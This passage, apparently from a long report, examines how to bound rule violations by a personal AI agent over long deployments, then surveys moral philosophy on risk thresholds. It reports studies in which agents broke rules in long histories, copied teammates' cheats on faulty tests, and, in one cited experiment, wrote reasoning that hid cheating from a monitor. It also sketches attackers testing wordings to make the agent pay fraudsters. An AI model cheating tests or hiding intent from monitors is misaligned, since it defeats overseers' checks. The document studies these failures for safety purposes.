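The test covered 103 scenarios of this kind, each run five times. With a short history, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of runs. The rate was the same with a long history if the current request repeated the rule, but it rose to 12.4% when the rule appeared only at the far end of the history. No one was attacking the agent or trying to confuse it. A test with only short histories would have underestimated the violation rate in long histories like these by a factor of about 12.

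The remedy stores each rule separately, adds it back to the prompt when a related task arrives, and checks actions before they run. It reduced these failures to zero with GPT-5.5. Repeats of one scenario aren't independent, so this result supports an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate.

An agent's own mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models, including larger ones, became less accurate when their record contained more of their earlier errors. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, so it may be smaller in current agents.

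Dependence also arises when several agents work together. In *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026), one agent continued from the files another had left. Both agents broke the policy in four times as many relays as would be expected if their violations were independent. The second agent's violation rate was 17.8% when tested from a clean start but 11.5% in the relay, so testing an agent alone can also overstate its violation rate in the combined system.

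*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) describes 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents. The agents were given programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade cheating and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. The experiments used six commercial models, but most of the agents ran on one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna.

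| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

In some experiments, Vaid changed only the label on an identical cheat, and agents copied it far more often when the label was "accepted". This is good evidence that the label itself affects behaviour. Rejection helped less than one would hope, perhaps because the rejected cheat still showed the agents a method that worked.

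Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents gave warnings, the share of cheats after three more rounds was 12% rather than 30%. Cheating also depended heavily on the problem and the model. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the results don't show how often cheating would start among agents that pay bills.

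They do show why even an accurate violation rate measured on agents working alone can mislead once agents share notes. Suppose 16 copies of the personal agent share notes on what has worked, and the rates for cheating apply to them. At the 7% rate measured on agents working alone, the expected number of violations in the first round is about one, and the chance of at least one is 69%. If the notes record that violation as a success, about 15 of the 16 will break the rule in the next round.

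### Changes in the world and in the agent

A guarantee also stops being valid when the conditions it depends on change. According to *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), the test prompts may include attacks, but their distribution must then stay the same.

A guarantee can allow for a limited shift if the makers leave a margin. If at most 0.5% of future weeks will be of a kind the tests didn't cover, a violation rate of at most 0.5% in the other weeks keeps the total below 1%, even if every uncovered week has a violation. Testers then need 598 clean weeks instead of 299.

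More refined methods, such as those in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) and *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026), limit how far the distribution may move rather than how many cases are new. The first multiplies this distance by the system's sensitivity to its inputs. Someone must know the maximum distance in advance, and the right response to any input must stay the same. Both requirements are hard to meet for an agent that reads letters, because nobody has a suitable measure of distance for language and a user may come to mean something new by "yes, sort it out".

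A new version of the underlying model is a more abrupt change. Zhao and colleagues ran a new model from the starting points of 99 recorded episodes, and it behaved differently in every one, so they could not use the old records to evaluate it. The old records were more useful when they changed only the check on the agent's actions. Because they had saved the state of the system before each risky step, they could rerun only the episodes that the new check would have interrupted. Given the existing log, this took about half as many calls to the agent as a new live test. However, developers have to save those states before they know what they will want to change.

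Frequent updates also lower the overall confidence, just as testing several versions at once does. If the company releases a new version every month, each needs 546 clean weeks instead of 299 to keep the chance of passing a bad version during the year below 5%. The company could release fewer updates, but known faults would then stay in place for longer.

### Changes in the people

Users change as they get used to the agent. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people reviewing code by AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. Some of this may be justified trust, but the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which looks more like habit. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time.

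This failure is awkward for rule A1 because the measured violation rate can fall as users pay less attention. In a simulated day of agent use, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) recorded 148 actions that the agent carried out under the user's own written policy even though they went beyond the user's task. Users had approved 133 of these actions, none of which would count as a violation of A1.

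More requests for approval may make matters worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) calculates, from a model of a reviewer who tires, that the safest policy is to request approval for fewer actions than possible. If the personal agent's user can read ten requests a day carefully, the agent should save those requests for the ten actions that matter most. The drawback is that the other ten actions go ahead with only a notice, which the user may never open.

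The makers could also watch for signs that reviewers are paying less attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. It also suggests that people regularly do the task without AI, which would maintain their skills but use up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

Attackers are a different problem because they don't pick letters at random. Suppose one wording in a million makes the agent pay a fraudster. An attacker can buy the same agent, try wordings at home until one works, and send it to all 100,000 users. The one-in-a-million figure then has no bearing on the risk. An attacker could also exploit tired users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions work anticipating attacks designed to wear people down with approval requests. Developers can hire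 testers to look for harmful wordings first, but they have to keep paying the testers, and a clean result covers only the methods tried. A fixed payment program that no wording can influence gives stronger protection but requires more taps from the user.

Training can have a similar effect without any attacker. If the developers reward the agent for a clean log, it may learn to keep the log clean in ways the predicate doesn't detect. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the training reward included the verdict of a monitor that read a model's reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid its intention. Tests kept out of training help, but *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends changing them regularly, so someone has to keep writing new ones.

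### Monitoring and expiry dates

Sequential monitoring can detect some of these changes while the agent is in use. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tests a method that updates its limit after every answer and lets a model answer only when the estimated risk is low enough. The researchers rearranged medical and mathematical questions so that, for example, the difficult ones came last. In several tests, methods with a fixed limit exceeded the permitted error rate in all ten runs, but the sequential method never did. The sequential method needs prompt feedback on whether each answer was right, which the personal agent's users often won't give.

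A monitor also needs enough data to detect a change. If one user's violation rate rises from 1% to 5% a week, the first violation after the rise will take 20 weeks on average to appear. Across 1,000 users, the same rise produces about 50 violations in the first week instead of 10. To see that increase, the company would have to examine the records of all 1,000 users, and it could still overlook a problem that affects only three of them.

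The makers can give the guarantee an expiry date to account for changes that monitoring may miss. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that lists, for each piece of evidence, the system's exact version and permissions, the test conditions, a review date and the events that would invalidate that evidence. The response is proportionate to the change, so if the personal agent gets access to a second bank, the makers might have to repeat the payment tests but not the tests on letters.

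According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the aviation standard DO-330 treats evidence as invalid after specified changes unless the applicant shows that it still holds, whereas AI governance documents usually have no expiry. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) asks developers to justify how long a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, will stay valid. The reviewers observed that DeepMind's safety case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which DeepMind was trying to improve.

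The right interval between tests is hard to choose. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) would base it on how quickly the same type of evidence has gone out of date in the past. This seems better than retesting annually for convenience, but a new product has no such history. A company that retests too often also spends money confirming what it already knows.

### Violations that can't be undone

A monitor that reacts after ten wrong bookings is good enough if the user can cancel all ten. It is much less useful for letters, which can't be recalled once sent. Suppose a faulty update makes one action in 1,000 an unauthorised letter. A fleet of 100,000 agents that takes two million actions a day would send 2,000 of these letters on the first day, or 20 if the company gave the update to 1% of users first. Releasing updates in stages limits the damage from a faulty one, but it also delays fixes for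 the remaining users.

Whether a violation can be reversed depends on when the user notices it as well as on the type of action. If a booking is free to cancel until Friday, the user can reverse it only if they notice the violation by then. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone, so users know where their attention matters.

Separating irreversible actions from the rest also makes testing easier. Suppose one of the personal agent's 20 daily actions is irreversible. A 0.99 guarantee that none of these actions violates the rule in a year has to cover 365 actions, not 7,300. Each may violate the rule up to 27 times in a million, and testers need about 109,000 irreversible actions without a violation instead of 2.2 million actions of all kinds, assuming independence. This reduction depends on sorting actions correctly, because a payment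 that the agent wrongly labels as refundable won't be held to the strict limit.

### Choosing between a rate, a budget and a lifetime bound

The makers can limit violations over a long deployment in three ways:

| Form | Example for the personal agent | Drawback | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate | On average, at most one action in 1,000 breaks the rule | Permits any number of violations in total | Frequent, minor faults that the user can correct |
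| Budget per period | At most a 1% chance of a violation each month | The risk adds up from month to month | Faults that people can find and repair within the period |
| Lifetime bound | At most a 1% chance of any violation, ever | Hard to meet and harder to show | Serious, irreversible violations |

A long-run rate is a suitable limit on clumsy wording in routine notices. If one notice in 1,000 is clumsy, the user can ask what it meant, and past ones do no further harm. A rate would be a poor limit on how often an agent empties a user's bank account, because a long period without incident, before or after, doesn't make up for the loss.

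A monthly budget suits bookings and refundable payments if the user checks the statement every month. If the months are independent and each has a 0.99 chance of no violation, the chance of no violation is 0.89 over a year and 0.30 over ten years. The makers should therefore also state the yearly figure.

Irreversible actions need a lifetime bound, and a constant risk per action can't satisfy one if the agent runs indefinitely. One solution is to shrink the risk budget every year. If the makers allow a risk of 0.5% in the first year and halve it each year after that, the total never exceeds 1%. The evidence must grow too, from 598 clean user-years for the first year to about 9,600 for the fifth. A fleet of 100,000 accumulates that much in five weeks, but it counts only if the agent and its users haven't changed and somebody would have noticed the violations. A simpler solution is to end the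 agent's authority to send letters after a fixed time and require the user to renew it. The bound then covers a known number of actions, but the makers need new evidence for each renewal if they want the bound to cover the user's whole life with the agent.

Each form also needs a limit for individual users. An agent that fails the same 1% of people every day would satisfy both a bound on the fleet average and a promise that 99% of users will have a clean year. To rule this out, the makers would have to run separate tests on groups where failures are likely to concentrate, such as users who write in a particular dialect. Each group needs its own 299 clean user-years, and the makers can test only the groups they have thought of.

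## Moral arguments for and against probability thresholds

A rate, a budget and a lifetime bound all allow some violations of the moral rule that the agent must never spend someone's money without asking or telling them. Replacing "do not do X" with "keep the chance of doing X below ε" therefore changes the rule, and moral philosophers disagree about whether the change is acceptable. They have argued mostly about killing and punishment, where far more is at stake than a £400 payment, but the problem has the same structure.

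The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* begins with a case from Frank Jackson. A doctor can treat a minor skin complaint with drug A, B or C. Drug A relieves the complaint. One of the other two cures it completely and the other kills the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The doctor ought to prescribe the cure given all the facts, but ought to prescribe A given the evidence, even though A is certain not to be the best drug.

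A threshold can only concern what someone ought to do given the evidence. If the personal agent pays £400 because a message looked like approval but the user meant something else, the payment was still unauthorised. A threshold might determine whether someone may let the agent run, knowing this could happen.

### Forbidding every risk, or only certainties

An absolute prohibition is one that no amount of good can override. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives as examples Kant's prohibition on breaking promises and Elizabeth Anscombe's on knowingly punishing the innocent. Supporters of such a prohibition have three ways to deal with an action that might break it.

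A moral rule could forbid any action that has a nonzero chance of breaking it. But this would forbid practically everything, since almost anything a person does might break some promise they have forgotten, and driving a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian. The rule could instead forbid only actions that are certain to break it, but almost nothing is certain, so it would hardly ever apply. The remaining option is to forbid an action whenever its probability of breaking the rule exceeds some threshold *t*, which corresponds to ε in a probabilistic guarantee.

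One objection to thresholds is that they are arbitrary, since nobody has a principled reason for choosing 0.1% over 0.2%. This seems a weak objection to a threshold adopted as a convention, because speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, though a convention needs someone with the authority to set it. The objection is stronger against the claim that morality itself contains such a number.

### Two permitted shots

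Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a more serious problem. Two skiers are coming down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. Your moral theory tells you to kill a deliberate attacker in defence of others but absolutely forbids killing someone who poses a threat innocently. You don't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing.

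Suppose *t* is 5%, and each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. You may shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is:

$$1-(1-0.04)^2 = 0.0784$$

This is above 5%, so the theory forbids shooting both. Philosophers call this the agglomeration problem, because permission for each shot doesn't imply permission for both. Judging each shot separately doesn't solve the problem if a marksman can hit both skiers with one bullet, because that single action has a 7.84% risk. The theory would then permit killing the skiers with two bullets but forbid killing them with one.

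Thresholds violate a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases where one action changes the effect of the other, such as when cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off.

A defender of thresholds could reply that the shots aren't independent in the relevant sense, because the first one uses up most of the permitted risk. Engineers reason this way when they divide a risk budget among an agent's actions. Huemer objects that this reply would make criminal justice impossible. Suppose *t* is 5% and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 1 in 20,000. If every case were close to this limit, a million convictions would include about 50 innocent people,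 so the courts would almost certainly exceed the threshold for the whole series. Counting each juror's risks separately doesn't help, because a jury that had once convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent might then have to demand 99% certainty, while a new jury could convict at 95%.

Huemer's objection is convincing about trials, because each defendant has a claim to the same standard of proof as the one before. But it doesn't count against every budget. The twentieth payment of the day need not be held to the same standard as the first, and the user whose money it is may reasonably care about the day's total.

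### Counting risk person by person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that constraints protect individuals, so you should consider the risk of violating each person's rights separately rather than add together risks to different people. On their view, you may shoot both skiers, with one bullet or two, because each faces only a 4% chance of being killed while innocent.

This handles the skiers well, but the problem remains when both risks fall on the same person. Huemer grants that such cases are rarer, which is true for courts because few people stand trial repeatedly. But they are normal for the personal agent, because all 140 of its actions in a week concern the same user.

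Huemer describes a case that is a bigger problem for the view. A soldier in a just war can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it took. Suppose the threshold *t* is 10% and that killing non-combatants violates their rights.

| Tactic | Risk to each person who might be innocent | Innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother | 10.1% | A 10.1% chance of one |
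| Bomb a building with 500 people, all combatants or all innocent | 10% | A 10% chance of 500 |
| Destroy one of ten cities of a million people, chosen at random | 10% | One million for certain |

The person-by-person rule forbids the first tactic and permits the third, because no one in the ten cities has more than a 10% chance of dying. Under this rule, any risk is acceptable if it is spread thinly enough, however many people it is sure to harm. A limit on each person's risk can therefore supplement a limit on the total, but not replace it.

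### A threshold from stochastic dominance

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, uses stochastic dominance to try to derive a threshold instead of choosing one. (Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences.) One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first, since it has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a better chance of paying $2. There seems to be no good reason to pick a dominated option.

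In Tarsney's main example, you have tickets for a big game this afternoon, but you may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. You can't remember, and you can't reach her. Keeping a promise counts as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad, while the pleasures of the afternoon have ordinary finite values:

| | You promised | You didn't promise |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the house | +∞ | +5 |
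| Go to the game | −∞ | +20 |

If there is a 50% chance that you promised, painting and the game each have a 50% chance of a value of at least 20. Painting is also certain to reach at least 5, whereas the game has only a 50% chance of doing so, and only painting can reach +∞. Painting therefore dominates. If the chance that you promised is 49%, the game is more likely to reach 20, so neither option dominates. The threshold is therefore exactly 0.5, but it falls to 0.4 if your team has a one-in-three chance of losing and a defeat would be worse than an afternoon of painting.

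This argument does derive a limit, but a very lenient one. A judge who followed it alone could sentence a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney replies that dominance sets only a minimum standard, and that deontologists can add stricter principles on other grounds. An ε of 0.01 would have to be justified on those other grounds.

The result also depends on treating compliance as infinitely good. If keeping the promise just avoids something infinitely bad, painting can't reach 20, so it dominates only if you are certain that you promised. This matters for prohibitions because people don't usually think that not killing a passer-by does infinite good. Tarsney notes that the assumption is unnecessary if the agent is also uncertain enough about the background value of every option.

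To answer the agglomeration problem, Tarsney proposes Minimalism, which applies the risk threshold only to single choices. Whether a combination of choices is permissible depends on whether the choices in it are. Shooting two skiers with one bullet counts as two choices if you could have shot either one alone, but as one choice if the only possible shot would hit both. If the threshold is 50% and each skier has a 40% chance of being innocent, Minimalism permits shooting both when you could shoot them separately. It forbids shooting both when you couldn't, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 64%. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive.

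Tarsney also argues that any absolutist who permits some risk will have to accept something equally strange. The argument starts from a permission to run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten, and proceeds by small changes:

1. A thousand people each run such a risk, independently, to save different groups of ten.
2. One person does so a thousand times in a lifetime.
3. That person does it all at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
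4. A master button does the work of the thousand.
5. Only the master button exists, so there is one choice.
6. The risks are linked, so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
7. The person knows the names of the ten.

Someone who accepts every step has agreed to kill ten known innocent people to save 10,000. Rejecting the second step would mean that one person may not take a risk that another may, merely because the first has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget". Tarsney finds that implausible and thinks the fifth step is the least bad place to stop.

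### Absolutism within expected utility theory

In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar suggests that deontologists were slow to address risk because ordinary decision theory looks like reasoning about consequences. Expected utility theory multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In *Axiological absolutism and risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that an absolutist can use this theory. Their example of an absolute claim is that you should always save a life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache.

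The method caps the total value of the lesser good. In an illustration from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100, while killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. Saving enough lives can then justify a risk of up to 10% of killing an innocent person, but never a certain killing. Anyone who sets a risk threshold of 1% is therefore treating the wrong as a hundred times worse than the most good that any benefit could do.

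The limit also varies below the ceiling. Suppose saving *n* people is worth 100 × (1 − 0.9^*n*), so saving ten is worth about 65 and saving twenty about 88. With a 6% chance that each skier is innocent, each shot has an expected cost of 60. Shooting one skier is worth it, but shooting the second adds only 23 to the benefit and another 60 to the cost, so under this theory you should save one group and let the other die. This differs from the inconsistency that Jackson and Smith found, because the second shot is no longer right once you have fired the first. But the ten people in the second group could fairly object that their lives count for less because the first group has been saved.

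Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* proves that a fixed limit on an action's own risk can't meet a set of modest conditions, whether the limit applies to probability, expected harm or variance. One condition is that when two options are equally good and you must choose one, you should choose the less wrongful. If the threshold is 1% and the only options carry risks of 2% and 40%, a fixed threshold forbids both and gives no reason to prefer the first. An adequate rule therefore has to compare the options with each other.

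Two such rules pass, the bounded rule and one that minimises expected wrongdoing first and considers benefits only to break ties. The second rule gives the slightest reduction in the risk of wrongdoing priority over any amount of good. Lee-Stronach justifies both by arguing that the value of a good result depends on how someone brings it about. On this view, if you make a society happy by having a child tortured, the happiness adds little or nothing to the moral worth of what you did. That is plausible when the same act does the good and the wrong, but it doesn't obviously explain why a rescue should count for less because of an earlier rescue that wronged nobody.

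Huemer would rather give up absolute prohibitions. On his view, an act with probability *p* of being a violation needs *p* times as much good to justify it as an act that is sure to be one. Suppose killing one innocent person is justified only if it saves 100 lives. A 4% risk of killing an innocent person then requires saving four lives, so you may shoot one skier to save ten people, or both to save twenty. The agglomeration problem disappears because harms and benefits add up in the same way. But the view also permits killing an innocent person to save 101 others. It doesn't support a fixed ε either, since a larger benefit would justify a larger risk.

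### Choosing again after a loss

None of these rules settles what to do after a risk has turned out badly. *Anton's Game* (Lazar 2016) examines this problem through a killer called Anton, who will kill a victim if you refuse to flip a coin. If you flip heads, the game ends and the victim lives. If you flip tails, Anton kills somebody else and you have to choose again. With a fair coin, the expected number of deaths if you keep flipping until the game ends is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

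The expected number of further deaths is one at every round, no matter how many people have already died. If it was acceptable to flip at the start, a calculation based only on future outcomes makes it acceptable to flip again after every loss, and there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that ten or more people die. Fabre and Moellendorf, who write about when to end a war, think that a decision-maker has a budget of harm fixed at the beginning. On that view, a single tails uses up the budget and you must let the victim die. Lazar considers this too severe but still thinks that past deaths count, and argues that expected utility theory needs changes to account for them.

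The odds may also change over time. In a lecture from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, a trolley either leaves safely or runs round a loop, kills the person tied there, and returns to the same junction. A villain ties a new person to the loop each time and controls the probabilities. At even odds, the expected number of deaths from then on is one. If the villain raises the chance of the loop to 90%, the expected number rises to nine. A policy that made sense in the first round then needs a new justification.

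A limit on the chance of *any* violation in a given period has a different fault. If an agent makes one unauthorised payment in a week, that week already counts as a violation, so a second payment doesn't affect whether the guarantee is met. A moral rule against such payments should still apply after the first one, so a guarantee meant to reflect the rule also needs a limit on the number of violations.

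### The designer's view and the user's view

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma considers a designer who decides in advance how a machine will make many choices for many people. Self-driving cars and robot nurses can't bear moral responsibility, so Thoma treats them as moral proxies, which decide on somebody's behalf. The moral proxy problem is that it is often unclear whether they decide on behalf of the user, who would otherwise have faced each choice alone, or of the designers and regulators, who control thousands of choices at once.

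Thoma uses two examples to show that the answer matters. In one, a rescue centre can reach only one of two accidents. In the other, a self-driving car must either pass close to a person stumbling at the roadside or change lanes in front of another car.

| Option | One choice | Many independent choices |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue, cautious | Saves one person for certain | 100 choices save 100 people |
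| Rescue, riskier | 50% chance of saving three | 100 choices save 150 on average, with under a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100 |
| Stay in lane | 0.3% chance of killing one | 100,000 choices kill 300 on average |
| Change lanes | 0.1% chance of killing two | 100,000 choices kill 200 on average, with about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250 |

In a single rescue, many people would save one life for certain rather than gamble on saving more, and Thoma considers this neither irrational nor immoral. Across a hundred rescues, the same caution will almost surely save fewer lives than gambling each time. The designer therefore has a strong reason to be neutral about risk, while the user may reasonably be averse to it. They can't resolve this disagreement by coordinating, because the designer's policy doesn't improve the odds in any single case and only replaces the user's choice with one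 the user would not have made.

According to Thoma, artificial agents are normally built to maximise the expected value of a stated objective, which already favours the designer's perspective, though few people acknowledge this. Thoma leaves the problem open because both answers have drawbacks. Following users' attitudes will almost certainly lead to more deaths overall. Following the designer's attitudes shifts control over many decisions from individuals to companies and governments. It also makes it harder to say that users and designers share responsibility, since a user could be blamed for a choice that only makes sense across thousands of cases.

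The case for the designer's risk neutrality requires the outcomes of the rescues to be independent, which Thoma explicitly assumes. If all hundred rescues depended on one fact, such as whether the same map was accurate, the riskier policy would save either 300 people or nobody. The designer would then face the same gamble as the user, with a hundred times as many lives at stake, and would have just as much reason for caution.

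### Who may set the limit

If a threshold is a convention, the people whose affairs are at stake have a good claim to choose it. Thoma argues for user settings because reasonable people disagree about risk, and companies and governments shouldn't impose one attitude on everyone. This argument works best when the risk falls on the user, but a driver's setting also affects the person at the roadside, who has had no say in it.

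When a user has expressed no preference, someone must choose for them. Lara Buchak argues that we should judge the effects on a person by their own attitude to risk, if we know it. Luc Bovens thinks that someone deciding for another person may reasonably be more cautious than that person would be. When the person's attitude is unknown, Thoma finds it attractive to use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For the personal agent, that would mean a low default ε, which the user could raise.

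Consent matters, though perhaps less than it seems to. People accept small risks of death for small benefits, such as when they cycle to the shops to save half an hour. Contractualists, who test a moral rule by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it, disagree about how to assess rules that permit such risks. Some consider each person's prospects beforehand, which a rule permitting slightly risky driving improves for everyone. Others consider the results, including those for the few people who die so that many can save time.

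*The best argument against deontology is about suitcases* describes an extreme case of agreement in advance. Three people are shut in suitcases, one on top of a track and two below, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the top person to their death saves the other two, which reduces everyone's risk of dying from two thirds to one third. All three would vote for the push, but it kills someone, and deontologists disagree about whether it is permissible. Rule A1 is an easier case because it protects the user's authority over their own affairs. A user who knowingly accepts a 1% chance of an unapproved booking has exercised that authority, but they can't accept a risk on behalf of the sister who receives an unapproved letter.

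Compensation is a weaker substitute. It can repair a financial loss, so it gives some reason to tolerate a higher ε for refundable payments. But some deontologists think that recklessly endangering a person wrongs them even if no harm results, and a company that pays only for actual losses would owe nothing to people it endangered but did not harm. Also, if paying afterwards made a violation acceptable, a company could permissibly break the rule whenever it was willing to pay.

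Sven Ove Hansson argues that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage", so whether the same people may bear a risk repeatedly depends on what they get in return. The personal agent's user bears the risk of all 7,300 actions a year but also benefits from them, which could meet this condition. A user whose dialect the agent keeps misreading bears far more risk and benefits less. Under Hansson's condition, that would count against the system even if the average violation rate were well below ε.
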